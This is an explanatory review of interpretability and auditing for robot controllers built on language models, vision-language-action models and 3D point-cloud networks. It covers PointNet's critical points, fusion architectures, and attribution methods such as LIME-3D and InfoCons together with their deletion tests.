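# Interpreting and auditing robot controllers built on 3D networks and language models

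## What these controllers are made of and what an auditor needs to know

A robot controller, or policy, is the function that turns a robot's observations and instructions into actions. For most of robotics' history, engineers wrote that function by hand. Many newer robots learn it from data instead. Neural networks process camera images or 3D measurements of the scene, and a language model, or a model derived from one, selects the actions. These robots accept ordinary sentences as commands and can work in rooms not arranged for them, but nobody can tell why a robot moved as it did just by inspecting its controller. Interpretability research tries to recover those reasons. Auditors, who examine whether a system someone else built meets stated requirements, often want to know them.

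Mehta, Sharma and Thiyagarajan (2025) reviewed the combination of language models with 3D sensing in *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy*. They call both the language models and the 3D networks "black boxes", and write that this opacity makes it hard to "audit decisions, verify safety and build trust". They offer no experiment to support this. The claim is plausible, but it covers several kinds of robot and several needs. Following one command, "put the cup on the shelf", through three designs makes it easier to judge.

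### A classical pipeline

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, trace the oldest design to the 1980s and 1990s, when engineers built perception, decision-making and movement as separate modules and wrote the rules for each. For the cup, such a robot would work roughly like this. A depth camera measures the scene, and a detector outputs the cup's position in the camera's coordinates, p_cam. A calibration matrix T, which an engineer measured when mounting the camera, converts it into the robot's coordinates: p_base = T · p_cam. A finite-state machine, meaning a list of stages with explicit conditions for moving between them, runs through reach, grasp, lift, carry and release. For each stage the software solves an equation f(q) = x, where x is the desired pose of the gripper, q is the set of joint angles that would produce it, and f follows from the lengths of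 the arm's links. A control law then sets the motor torques, for instance

τ = K_p · e + K_d · ė + g(q)

where e is the gap between the target and measured joint angles, ė is the rate at which the gap changes, K_p and K_d are constants that the engineer chose, and g(q) is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity.

Suppose the cup falls to the floor because the gripper opened four centimetres short of the shelf. Every intermediate quantity has a name and a unit, so an investigator can compare the logged values to look for the error. The detector may have misplaced the shelf, somebody may have bumped the camera so that T no longer held, or the arm may have lagged behind its target. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) have this sort of pipeline in mind when they write, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, that methods for interpreting newer controllers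 fall far short of it.

Classical robots are a little less transparent than this comparison suggests. Ma and colleagues point out that engineers began putting learned components into these systems in the 1990s, mostly for perception, while leaving the rest of the structure alone. A "classical" robot may well have an opaque detector at the front, but that detector outputs a position, which anyone can check with a tape measure. The design's main drawback is that it is narrow, since somebody has to write the stages for every new task.

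### A language-model planner with separate skills

The newer designs are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training rather than from an engineer. The arithmetic is arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new list on. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit until the outputs match the examples, without anyone assigning a meaning to a particular weight or activation.

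A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers, and it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose distinctive operation is attention. Mehta and colleagues write it as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token (the rows of Q, K and V, where d is the length of a key). It compares each query with all the keys, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and replaces the token's representation with the weighted sum of the values. The numbers for "shelf" can then include information from "cup" and "on".

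The simplest way to use such a model in a robot is to have it plan and leave the movement to other software. *Large Language Models for Robotics* (2023), by Zeng, Gan and colleagues, describes Google's PaLM-SayCan of 2022, which works this way. The language model breaks a command into steps and scores each available skill for relevance. A value function, which is a learned estimate of success, scores whether the robot could carry out that skill in its current state. SayCan multiplies the two scores. Suppose the gripper is empty and "place the cup on the shelf" scores 0.5 for relevance but only 0.02 for feasibility, a product of 0.01, while "pick up the cup" scores 0.4 and 0.8, a product of 0.32. With these invented numbers, the robot would pick up the cup.

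An auditor can inspect the list of skills, the scores in the log, and the order of the steps. If the cup falls, the auditor can tell from the log whether the plan was wrong or a skill failed. The log does not show why the language model assigned 0.4 to one phrase and 0.5 to another, or what happened inside the skill.

Google's current robots keep the same division of labour but use much stronger parts. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that observes the room, works out the steps, hands each movement to a second model and tracks progress until the task is done. One demonstration is similar to the cup example: a humanoid is told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", walks to a table, fetches the can and places it. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the reasoning model outputs only text, so a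 person can, in principle, read what it sends to the rest of the robot. It is harder to determine whether written reasoning reflects what actually drove the choice.

How much an auditor can learn from the log depends on the level at which the language model gives commands. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let several language models control simulated and real robots at different levels of abstraction, starting with direct motor commands. A log of high-level calls is short and readable, but it omits the details of the movement, which the skills handle. A log of motor commands includes those details but is about as hard to interpret as a list of torques. Language models are improving quickly at the higher levels. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, an exercise with a robot dog, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the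 tasks that the human participants had completed, though it still struggled to move a beach ball precisely. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, argues that general models could soon be quite competent at using robots, which would make this design more important.

### A vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs motor values instead of using the list of skills. *AdaVLA* (2026) defines it as a policy p(A | o). The observation o consists of camera images, an instruction and the robot's state, such as its joint angles. The output A is an action chunk, a table of motor values for the next H time steps. A chunk with 50 steps and seven values per step (six to move the gripper and one to open or close it) has 350 numbers. The robot executes some or all of the steps, takes new pictures and computes the next chunk.

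Developers start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, typically with people demonstrating the task. The transformer treats images much as it treats words, cutting each camera view into small squares and turning each square into a token. With squares 16 pixels wide, a view of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. These pass through the layers together with the tokens of the instruction. Attention mixes information from all these tokens, and no layer has a labelled slot for a particular fact, such as the position of a cup.

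The network outputs motion in one of two ways. In OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion weights, the developers reassigned some rarely used vocabulary entries as action tokens, which Häon and colleagues call the most common strategy. Each action token stands for one of 256 intervals of a motor value. The network generates these tokens as it would generate a sentence, and a lookup table converts them into numbers.

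Other VLAs have an action expert, a separate and usually smaller transformer that generates continuous motion from the activations of the vision-language part, known as the backbone. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) credits π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, with introducing the version that now dominates this literature, which rests on a technique called flow matching. Training takes a recorded motion a₁ and a random one a₀, and blends them:

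a_t = t · a₁ + (1 − t) · a₀, with t between 0 and 1.

The expert v receives the blend a_t, the value of t and the context c from the backbone. Training reduces the squared error ‖v(a_t, t, c) − (a₁ − a₀)‖² between the expert's output and the direction from the noise to the recorded motion. On the robot, where there is no recorded motion, the expert starts from pure noise and follows its predicted direction in a few steps (ten in the set-up that *AdaVLA* times) to reach a motion. Identical pictures can lead to different motions if the starting noise differs. Replaying an incident exactly therefore requires the starting noise as well as the video, and a robot's log may not include the noise.

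This design differs most from a planner with skills in the link between backbone and expert, which carries many thousands of unlabeled numbers instead of a sentence. In the main test model of *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), the expert has 28 layers, as many as the backbone, and uses the backbone's activations at every layer.

Some VLAs do have readable parts. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a model from Physical Intelligence with a backbone of four billion weights and an action expert of 860 million. Besides the overall command, the model can take a short text naming the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door", and generated images of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The researchers added the images because the text does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. They also left out each of these inputs at random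 during training, so the model can run without them. An auditor can usefully read the subtask and look at the images, but these are inputs to the network and don't show how it used them.

If a VLA's gripper drops a cup four centimetres short of the shelf, the investigator has the camera images, the instruction, the commanded motion and, given access, every activation between input and output. The commanded motion will also be four centimetres short, but the investigator will have no T to recheck.

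### Cameras and point clouds

Most leading VLAs use ordinary cameras, so they have to infer depth from flat images. π0.7 takes camera images and joint positions. Google DeepMind's model card (a short public description of a model) for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists text, images and the robot's own state as inputs.

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D positions from a depth camera or a laser scanner (LiDAR). Point clouds have three main uses in robotics. The first is detecting cars and pedestrians. Mehta and colleagues report that self-driving vehicles rely predominantly on LiDAR because it measures distance accurately and works better than depth cameras in changing light, so their detection networks often work on points. The second is manipulation, where some policies take point clouds as input. PolarNet, for example, combines a point cloud with an instruction to guide a robot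 arm. The third is answering questions about a scanned object or scene, which 3D language models such as PointLLM and LiDAR-LLM do. Many of these systems build on PointNet, an early network for raw points.

Of the 15 models in the review's table of input types, 14 accept point clouds, but most of those describe or search scenes and do not control movement. The review's "LLM-driven robots" with 3D vision are so far two groups, models that interpret 3D scenes and models that control robots, with a modest overlap. Evidence about the opacity of a LiDAR detector may not apply to a VLA that has never received a point cloud, so each needs to be examined separately.

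### Three needs in one sentence

Auditing a decision means reconstructing why the robot took a particular action. If it left a cup on the very edge of a shelf, the cause might be glare on the lens, the wording of the command or a habit of the people who gave the demonstrations. A useful explanation supports a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have put the cup further back without the glare. Of an auditor's needs, this is the one that opacity most clearly obstructs, because a replay repeats the computation without showing which part of it mattered. An investigator can still learn something, even from a network that nobody understands, by changing the pictures or the wording and running the model again.

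Verifying safety means establishing a bound on a robot's future behaviour across a whole set of situations, for example that the gripper moves slower than some limit for every observation in the set. The auditor does not need to know why the network acts as it does. A speed limiter between the network and the motors enforces that bound even if the network's weights are random. Google DeepMind recommends protections of this kind for its on-device model: low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, safety mechanisms in the hardware, and a separate reasoning model for hazards that depend on meaning. The reasoning model is needed because a force limit cannot stop a robot from gently placing a cup of drain cleaner on a shelf that a child can reach.

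"Build trust" is the weakest phrase of the three, because people can come to trust a robot that doesn't deserve it. Users need to know when to rely on the robot, so that they leave it alone when it would succeed and step in when it would fail. A track record helps with this, even without an explanation of the robot's behavior. Google DeepMind tested its on-device model on robot bodies introduced late in training, and the success rate reached 53.3% on one (the SO101) and 75.6% on another (the Dexmate). Someone who knows those figures will not trust either robot with a task where a failure would do damage. But nobody can predict from an average which attempt will fail. An explanation might help with that, if it makes people's predictions more accurate and not just more confident.

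### Secret weights and unreadable weights

Some controllers are opaque because their developers keep the weights secret. Google DeepMind distributes the on-device model only to "trusted testers", and its model card describes the architecture in one sentence. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google's newest VLA in November. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models through a cloud service, where customers send data and get actions back. Outsiders can test such a system as far as the terms of access allow, but they cannot inspect its internals.

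OpenVLA is opaque in another sense, even though its seven billion weights are public. Anyone can download them all, record every activation during a rollout (one complete attempt at a task) and still be unable to say why the gripper opened early.

If a court or a customer obtained the source code of a secret classical pipeline, they could check its equations and calibration values, and most of the opacity would be gone. If the maker of a VLA had to disclose its model, the weights would be open, like OpenVLA's, but still unreadable. Contracts and legal duties can therefore remove secrecy, but making the weights readable is a research problem. Secrecy also makes that research harder. Researchers outside the companies need open weights to study activations, as Häon and colleagues did with OpenVLA and a version of π0, so their findings come from models that may differ a good deal from those in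 the most capable robots.

### LIBERO, the common test bench

Many experiments on open VLAs use LIBERO, a 2023 simulation benchmark designed for research on lifelong learning, which is a robot's ability to carry knowledge from one task to the next. A simulated arm receives an instruction and camera views of a household scene, and researchers measure the share of rollouts that end in the required state. VLA studies usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each.

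| Suite | What changes between tasks | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the objects stand | Pick up the bowl from a particular place and put it on the plate |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object to handle | Put a named grocery item into the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | The goal, with the same objects and layout | Open a drawer, or put the bowl on the stove |
| LIBERO-Long | Scenes, objects and goals, over several steps | Put two items into the basket, one after the other |

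For interpretability research, the simulator has two advantages over a real kitchen. It records the true position of every object, so researchers can check an explanation against those positions. It can also repeat a run exactly. Häon and colleagues fixed the random seeds of their LIBERO-Long rollouts to compare otherwise identical runs with and without their changes to the network. However, researchers normally fine-tune a VLA on demonstrations of the same tasks they test it on. A high score on LIBERO-Spatial therefore shows that the model can put a familiar bowl on a familiar plate, but gives little evidence of how it would handle new objects in a new setting.

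## How a point-cloud network reaches its output

In a robot that measures its surroundings as a point cloud, an encoder turns the points into activations for the rest of the controller. PointNet, the oldest encoder still in use, is simple enough to follow by hand, so it helps show where the reasons for an output start to get lost. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) designed it to recognise objects and tested it mainly on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 categories such as chairs, airplanes and guitars. They sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each object and trained the network to output the object's category.

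### A shared function, a maximum and a classifier

PointNet computes

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = g( max h(xᵢ) )

PointNet's classifier first applies a small neural network, h, to each point. This network takes the point's three coordinates and outputs a list of 1,024 numbers, one per channel. It uses the same weights for every point, and its output for one point does not depend on the others. Then, for each channel, the classifier keeps the largest value that any point produced. This step, called max-pooling, leaves a single list of 1,024 numbers for the whole object. A second small network, g, converts that list into a score for each category.

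The network takes a maximum because the points in a cloud have no fixed order. A scanner could list the same 1,024 points in any order, and the answer should not change. Qi and colleagues tried several ways to achieve this. An ordinary network that took the points as one long list classified only 24.2% of the objects correctly. Sorting the points first raised this to 45.0%, but no sorting rule is stable, since a tiny movement of one point can change its place in the list and shift the others along. A recurrent network, which reads the points one at a time, reached 78.5%.

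The remaining options were symmetric functions, whose result is the same in any order. Averaging each channel over the points and taking its maximum both solve the ordering problem, but the maximum was more accurate, at 87.1% compared with 83.8%. The maximum also affects interpretation because, unlike an average, it depends only on the point with the largest value in each channel. The points that have the largest value in at least one channel are the critical points.

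### Four points by hand

Suppose a cloud has four points and h has three channels.

| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Point A has the largest value in the first channel, B in the second and C in the third. D doesn't have the largest value in any channel, so deleting it leaves the pooled list at (5, 4, 2) and every score unchanged, whatever g is. Adding a fifth point with the values (3, 3, 1) would also change neither the list nor the scores.

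Qi and colleagues proved the general result that the output stays the same as long as the cloud keeps its critical points and no added point exceeds the pooled value in any channel. There can be no more critical points than channels. When the researchers plotted the critical points, the plots looked roughly like a skeleton of the object. This also helps explain why PointNet copes well with missing points. With half the points removed, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points if the remaining points were well spread out and by 3.8 if they were chosen at random.

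In *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) express the same fact in terms of gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a point moves slightly. With N points and F channels, at least N − F points have a gradient of zero. For a cloud of 10,000 points and 1,024 channels, that is at least 8,976 points. PointNet's own test objects have 1,024 points and 1,024 channels, so this minimum is zero, but in practice one point often has the highest value in many channels, which leaves other points with a gradient of zero.

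The full PointNet includes two small alignment networks, called T-Nets, and the guarantee is exact only without them. The first T-Net computes a matrix from the whole cloud and uses it to rotate or stretch the points before h processes them. A point that supplies none of the final channel maxima can therefore still affect the output by changing that matrix.

### Why a critical point may not matter

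Suppose that g computes the score for "mug" from the second channel alone. A and C are still critical, but deleting either leaves the score at 4, and only B affects it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InfoCons*, object to critical points as explanations because the method covers the encoder and leaves out the classifier that follows. InfoCons and other later attribution methods are designed to correct this.

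Removing B does not reduce the score to zero, because C then supplies the second channel's value, which is 3. If C is also removed, D supplies a value of 1, although removing D alone would have had no effect. How much a point matters therefore depends on which other points are present. Real scans contain many such substitutes, because neighbouring points on a smooth surface have almost the same features and tiny differences determine which one supplies the maximum. Levi and Gilboa observed that the choice of critical points looks nearly random away from an object's prominent regions.

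So even in the simplest network, the critical points only partly explain the output. They rule out the points that had no influence, but do not show which of the remaining points raised the score for "mug" or what the second channel responds to.

### A guitar made of one point

Li and colleagues report in a footnote that when they placed all 1,024 points at the origin, PointNet classified the cloud as "guitar" with 99.2% certainty.

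The formula shows how this can happen. All the points have identical features, so the maximum equals the features of any one of them, and the output is g(h(0)). The classifier divides 100% among 40 categories, none of which is "not an object", so one of them must score highest. The output may be "guitar" because guitars are long and thin, but that is a guess. The critical-point analysis is complete here, since any single point determines the output, but it doesn't explain why that output is "guitar".

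The result shows that a high score is not evidence that the network has found a shape. It also shows that the centre of the coordinate system is not a neutral place to put a point, which is a problem for attribution methods that simulate deleting points by moving them towards the centre. Because the result comes from one unusual input to one network, it does not indicate how often real scans produce confident mistakes. However, robots can encounter similar inputs. Many depth cameras report zero where a measurement fails, and software that does not filter out these zeros will place many points at the camera's position. A check outside the network that counts distinct points would detect this.

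### Later networks mix each point with its neighbours

The function h processes one point at a time, so nothing computed before the maximum reflects how nearby points are arranged, and that arrangement is what defines an edge or a curved handle. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies PointNet repeatedly to nested groups of points. The network gathers the points around a number of centres, runs a small PointNet on each group, and uses the pooled results as the points for the next round.

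This gives point D an effect it did not have in PointNet. If A and D form one group and B and C form the other, the groups pool to (5, 1, 1) and (2, 4, 2). The 1 in the first group's second channel comes from D. If the next layer computes twice the first channel plus the second, it gives 11 for the first group and 8 for the second. The maximum is 11 and depends on both A and D, since it would be 10 without D.

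DGCNN, which *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (2018) introduced, links each point to its k nearest neighbours. *Learning Category-Level Manipulation Tasks from Point Clouds with Dynamic Graph CNNs* (2022) used it to control a robot, and gives the first layer as

xᵢ = max over neighbours j of ReLU( θ · (pᵢ − pⱼ) − φ · pᵢ )

where pᵢ and pⱼ are positions, θ and φ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The feature of a point thus depends on its own position and on its offset from a neighbour. In later layers the network picks the neighbours afresh, and "near" then means having similar features, wherever the points are in the room. Two points on opposite legs of a table can become neighbours. With 20 neighbours per point, a feature can depend on some 400 points after two layers and on all 1,024 after three.

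Point transformers use attention to mix information between points. Point Transformer v3, which several recent robot policies use, arranges the points in a sequence and cuts the sequence into groups (Chen, Pacaud and Schmid, 2026, *PointACT*). Attention operates only within each group. The network then thins out the points and repeats the process. Qi and colleagues had rejected sorting as a way to handle the input, but here it only determines which points exchange information.

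If a network that groups points ends in a maximum, software can still list the features that supplied each maximum value, but those features no longer belong to single points. Li and colleagues trained a scoring network to pick out the important points. The scores followed the strength of each point's features in PointNet, but nearly every point was scored as important in networks that group points. The researchers attributed this to the entanglement of each point with its neighbours.

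### Why 3D features are hard to name

An auditor who has found an influential feature also needs to know what it represents. For image networks, researchers commonly collect the image patches that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they share, such as a wheel or fur. A patch has colour and texture, and people can often name it on its own. But people can't tell what twenty bare points from the handle of a cup represent without seeing the rest of the cup.

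PointNet is in one respect easier to inspect than an image network. Since h takes only three coordinates, each channel is a function over 3D space, and a researcher can plot it completely by running a grid of positions through h. But the plot only shows the region the channel responds to, such as a slab near the top of the space, and that region might contain the back of a chair in one cloud and a lampshade in another. Rotating the object also changes which parts fall in the region. When Levi and Gilboa rotated objects, the total strength of a point's features in PointNet changed by 2,873% on average, compared with 1% in a network designed to be insensitive to rotation.

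Li and colleagues add that point clouds typically lack the visible boundary between object and background that images usually have, and that the many points in a cloud repeat the same information. An explanation may therefore highlight one set of points when another would have done as well.

An explanation can still name a part of an object when the 3D model is clean. One of PointNet's other test sets, for example, has 16,881 shapes on which people labelled parts such as chair legs and cup handles. A robot's camera, however, usually captures a cluttered scene from one side, so half of a cup's handle may be missing.

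### Point encoders inside robot policies

*3D Diffusion Policy* (Ze, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DP3, a policy whose encoder is close to the basic PointNet. One depth camera measures the scene. The software discards all points outside a box the engineers define, keeps 512 or 1,024 of the rest, and drops their colour. The same three-layer network processes each point, max pooling combines the results, and a final layer compresses them to 64 numbers. A diffusion model uses those numbers and the robot's pose to generate the motion from random noise, much like a flow-matching action expert.

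The researchers also tested standard encoders in the same policy on six simulated tasks. Their own encoder averaged a 78.3% success rate, compared with 15.7% for the original PointNet, 2.2% for PointNet++ and 1.0% for an early point transformer. Most of the gap between PointNet and their encoder came from the T-Nets and a normalisation step called BatchNorm. With both removed, PointNet reached 72.5%.

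Fortunately for auditors, the encoder that worked best is also one for which the critical-point guarantee holds. With 256 channels, as in the PointNet variant closest to DP3's encoder, at least 768 of 1,024 points cannot have affected the motion at a given step, and a log could list those that might have. An auditor can also tell, without analyzing activations, that anything outside the box, such as a person's arm, is absent from the network's input.

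The list of possible influences lets an investigator trace the computation only as far as the 64 numbers. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) notes that policies of this kind typically pair a light point encoder with a heavy decoder, so most of the computation comes after the part that is easy to analyse. The same is true of *Point Bridge* (2026), which still encodes its points with PointNet but passes the result to a transformer.

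Larger models have since adopted more complicated encoders. *Utonia* (2026) trained a single point transformer on clouds from aerial surveys, LiDAR, indoor cameras, CAD models and video, and found that the transformer's features improve VLAs. If many developers use the same encoder, their robots may share its weaknesses.

### What fusion hides

Developers combine a VLA's point encoder with images and language in several ways. One is to turn the points into tokens. *SAR3D* (2024) explains how the 3D language model PointLLM does this. A pretrained encoder processes the point cloud, a second network called a projector converts the result into tokens of the right size, and the model places these next to the text tokens. Only the projector changes in the first stage of training, until the point features fit in among the word tokens. The point tokens do not correspond to words, so nobody can read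 them as text.

*Any3D-VLA* (2026) merges points and images before they reach the language model. It assigns each point to the image square it falls on and gives each square the 3D features of its points. Squares without points get a learned placeholder. Depth cameras often fail on glass, so a drinking glass might enter the model as a picture plus placeholders. An auditor could count the placeholders but could not tell from the count how the model made up for the missing depth.

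Another approach leaves the vision-language part unchanged and adds the points to the action expert. In *PointVLA*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started from DexVLA, a model that uses only camera images and whose action expert has 32 blocks of layers. They skipped blocks while the robot folded shirts and found that the early blocks were essential, but that the robot could still fold shirts with up to five consecutive later blocks skipped. They added the point features to the activations of five of these less important blocks and kept most of the original action expert frozen.

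In one test, a photo of a package of detergent, shown on a screen, replaced the real package on a conveyor belt. DexVLA repeatedly tried to pick up the photo, and PointVLA did not. Since PointVLA is DexVLA with point-cloud input added, this is good evidence that the points influenced its behaviour. It is harder to establish which points did so and through which block. An investigator can record the image-based and point-based activations separately just before the network adds them. The next block receives only the sum, and a sum of 7 could come from 5 + 2 or 1 + 6.

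PointACT lets the action expert exchange information with the points at several levels of detail. It divides the cloud into K windows, copies the action tokens, which will become the motion, into each window, lets them exchange information with the points there, and averages the copies. If one channel of an action token has the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 in four windows, the average is 2, the same as if all four values were 2. The average alone therefore does not show whether the result came from one part of the scene or from all of it.

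The same three researchers went further in November. In Chen, Pacaud and Schmid's *Hi3R-VLA* (2026), each point also receives image features from the places where it appears in the camera views, at every stage of the encoder. The instruction enters too. The network compresses it into one list of numbers and computes from that a scale γ and a shift β for each layer, so that a point's features f become

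(1 + γ) ⊙ LN(f) + β

where LN brings the features to a standard range and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. All the points in a layer share γ and β. Replacing "cup" with "bowl" in the command can therefore change the features of every point in the room, including those on the wall. A strong feature at the rim of the cup may be due to its shape, its colour, the wording or some combination of them.

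Separate input streams would be easier to audit, but this model succeeded more often when the instruction and images were merged into the point features. On 24 simulated tasks, adding the instruction to the point features raised the success rate from 57.6% to 66.1%, even though the action expert already received the instruction directly. With images, the success rate was 67.9% when they went only to the action expert and 71.9% when the encoder merged them into the points instead.

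The geometry remains easier to check than in a VLA that uses only images. Hi3R-VLA builds its cloud from calibrated cameras, so an investigator can recheck the calibration if somebody bumps a camera. The model also predicts where the gripper will be, in metres and in the same coordinates as the points. In one variant the robot moves to that predicted position, and an investigator can compare it with the edge of the shelf. But the real arm executed separately predicted joint angles, and the predicted position only guided the model's attention. The investigator can convert the joint angles into a gripper position and compare it with the predicted one. If both are four centimetres short of the shelf, the error is not in the joint angles alone, but the comparison doesn't show whether the points, the images or the wording of the instruction caused it.

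## Attribution maps for 3D networks and how to test them

Once a network has mixed its points, an investigator can no longer list the ones that had no influence. Attribution methods instead give each point a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output. Colouring the point cloud by these scores produces an attribution map, also called a saliency map. Most of these methods explain classifiers, which name a single object. A few explain the detectors that find cars and pedestrians in LiDAR scans.

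*PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines a point's contribution as the rise in the network's loss when the point is missing. The loss measures how wrong the network is about the object's true category. This definition is clear but takes a lot of computation to apply. Because points can substitute for one another, a full account would have to cover every combination of them. With 1,024 points there are 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations, so every attribution method takes some kind of shortcut.

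### Moving points towards the centre

Zheng and colleagues replace deletion with movement. They reason that points at the centre of an object carry no information about its shape, so moving a point there should be much like deleting it. A gradient gives the effect of a small movement for all points at once. Their score for a point is

s = −(∂L/∂r) · r^(1+α)

where L is the loss, r is the point's distance from the centre and α is a constant that they set to 1. A point scores high if the loss would rise as it moved inwards.

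One experiment tested whether moving points to the centre of a cloud has the same effect as deleting them. It used thousands of pairs of clouds, with 100 points deleted from one cloud in each pair and the same 100 points moved to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of the pairs. This supports using the full move as a stand-in for deletion, but the gradient measures only the first tiny step of that move.

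### Dropping parts and fitting a simple model

LIME, a general method for explaining classifiers, needs no gradients. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, adapted it to point clouds as LIME-3D. Their software groups the points into clusters, usually 128. It drops a random selection of clusters, runs the classifier on the rest and records the score for the predicted category. After 1,000 runs it fits a linear model:

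score ≈ w₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₂₈c₁₂₈

Here c₁ is 1 if the first cluster was present and 0 if it was dropped, and the other clusters are coded the same way. Runs that dropped few clusters count for more in the fit. The weight w₁ is the first cluster's attribution. Because the method needs only inputs and scores, an auditor could use it on a network whose weights are secret.

The linear model only roughly approximates the classifier, accounting for about 35% of the variation in PointNet's scores. Part of the gap probably arises because some parts of an object can substitute for others. If either the rim or the handle is enough for PointNet to recognize a mug, removing one has no effect but removing both has a large one. A linear model can't reproduce this pattern because it gives each part a fixed weight.

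In *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE*, Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024) changed how the fit weights each run. On the airplane they examined, the maps were identical to LIME's. The linear model accounted for 54% of the variation with 32 clusters, compared with 53% for LIME, and both fell to about 29% with 128 clusters. They also tested stability by attaching a ball of 30 points to the airplane in various places. The overlap between the most important clusters before and after adding the ball averaged 0.78, where 1 would mean no change.

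The choice of clusters can change which parts of an object appear most important. Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, divided a chair into clusters and removed one at a time. With three clusters, the most important part was the top of the chair. With more clusters, the most important parts were a front corner of the seat and the bottom of a leg. The network and the chair stayed the same, so an auditor could get a different explanation by changing only the number of clusters.

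Mulawade and colleagues therefore use parts that people recognise, such as wings and wheels, obtained from 16 segmentation networks, one for each category of object. The score of a part is the change in the classifier's output when the part is removed. They remove a part by moving its points onto a random point of what remains. Moving them to the centre could leave a clump between the legs of a chair that looks like an extra piece of furniture. When they removed an airplane's wings, all 16 outputs were the same whether the points were moved to the tail or the fuselage. This has to be so for their classifier, which is based on PointNet, because copies of a remaining point cannot change any channel's maximum. In a network that groups neighbours, the copies could fill up a neighbourhood and alter its features.

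Maps that use recognisable parts are easier to discuss. The wings mattered most to the classifier in four airplanes with two engines each, and the fuselage mattered most in four airplanes with four engines each. The researchers noticed that when they removed the wings from a four-engine airplane, the two engines left on each side still outlined an airplane. But the software uses the classifier's predicted category to choose the network that segments the object into parts. If the classifier mistakes a chair for an airplane, the software will look for wings on the chair, so the method is least dependable for misclassifications, the errors an auditor most wants to explain.

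### Reading the network's features

Levi and Gilboa score each point without repeated runs, by summing the absolute values of its features just before pooling. In their timings, this takes 0.003 milliseconds per cloud, compared with 50 seconds for LIME with 128 clusters.

In the four-point example used earlier to explain max-pooling, A has the features 5, 0 and 1, which sum to 6. The features of B, C and D also sum to 6, so the method would rank all four points equally, although deleting D has no effect on the output. Levi and Gilboa accept this because they want to measure a point's potential to contribute, not its actual contribution. An auditor who wants to know what caused a particular output needs the actual contribution. The score also ignores the classifier after the pooling step.

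### InfoCons

Li and colleagues designed InfoCons to include the classifier. It looks for a subset C of the cloud x that is as informative as possible about the network's decision y while keeping as little of the cloud as possible:

maximise I(C; y) − β · I(x; C)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The constant β sets the penalty for keeping information, so at β = 0 the best choice would be to keep every point.

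Nobody can compute these quantities directly for a real network, so the researchers train a second, smaller network to approximate the solution. It takes the features z from a middle layer and outputs a mask m with values between 0 and 1. The mask blends the features with random noise ε, which has the same mean and variance as real features:

ẑ = m ⊙ z + (1 − m) ⊙ ε

Training then maximises the expected value of

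log q(y | ẑ) − β · D_KL(ẑ ‖ q(ẑ))

The first term is high when the rest of the classifier can still produce the decision from the blended features. The second term is a penalty that grows as those features differ more from plain noise. A point therefore keeps its features only if they help the decision enough to outweigh the penalty. A point's score is its average mask value.

In networks that group points, setting a point's features to zero would also remove information about its neighbours. Using noise with realistic statistics instead is meant to remove only what is specific to the point and keep a coarse version of the neighbourhood.

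Li and colleagues applied InfoCons to eight networks, including PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and two transformers. They tested it mostly on ModelNet40, but also on ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects, and KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. The method needs tuning because the result depends on β and on the choice of layer. For one of the transformers, the researchers show failures in which changing β or the size of the masking network did not produce a recognisable part. The explainer is also a neural network, with 2.4 million weights, so an auditor who uses it has a second opaque component to worry about.

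### The deletion test

An attribution map can look sensible and still be wrong about which points the network relies on. The usual test is to delete the points with the highest scores and measure how far accuracy falls. If the scores are right, accuracy should fall further than it does after deleting the same number of points at random.

Zheng and colleagues removed 200 of the 1,024 points from each ModelNet40 object, five at a time, recalculating the scores after each step. PointNet's accuracy dropped to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% after random deletion and 58.1% with the best strategy based on critical points.

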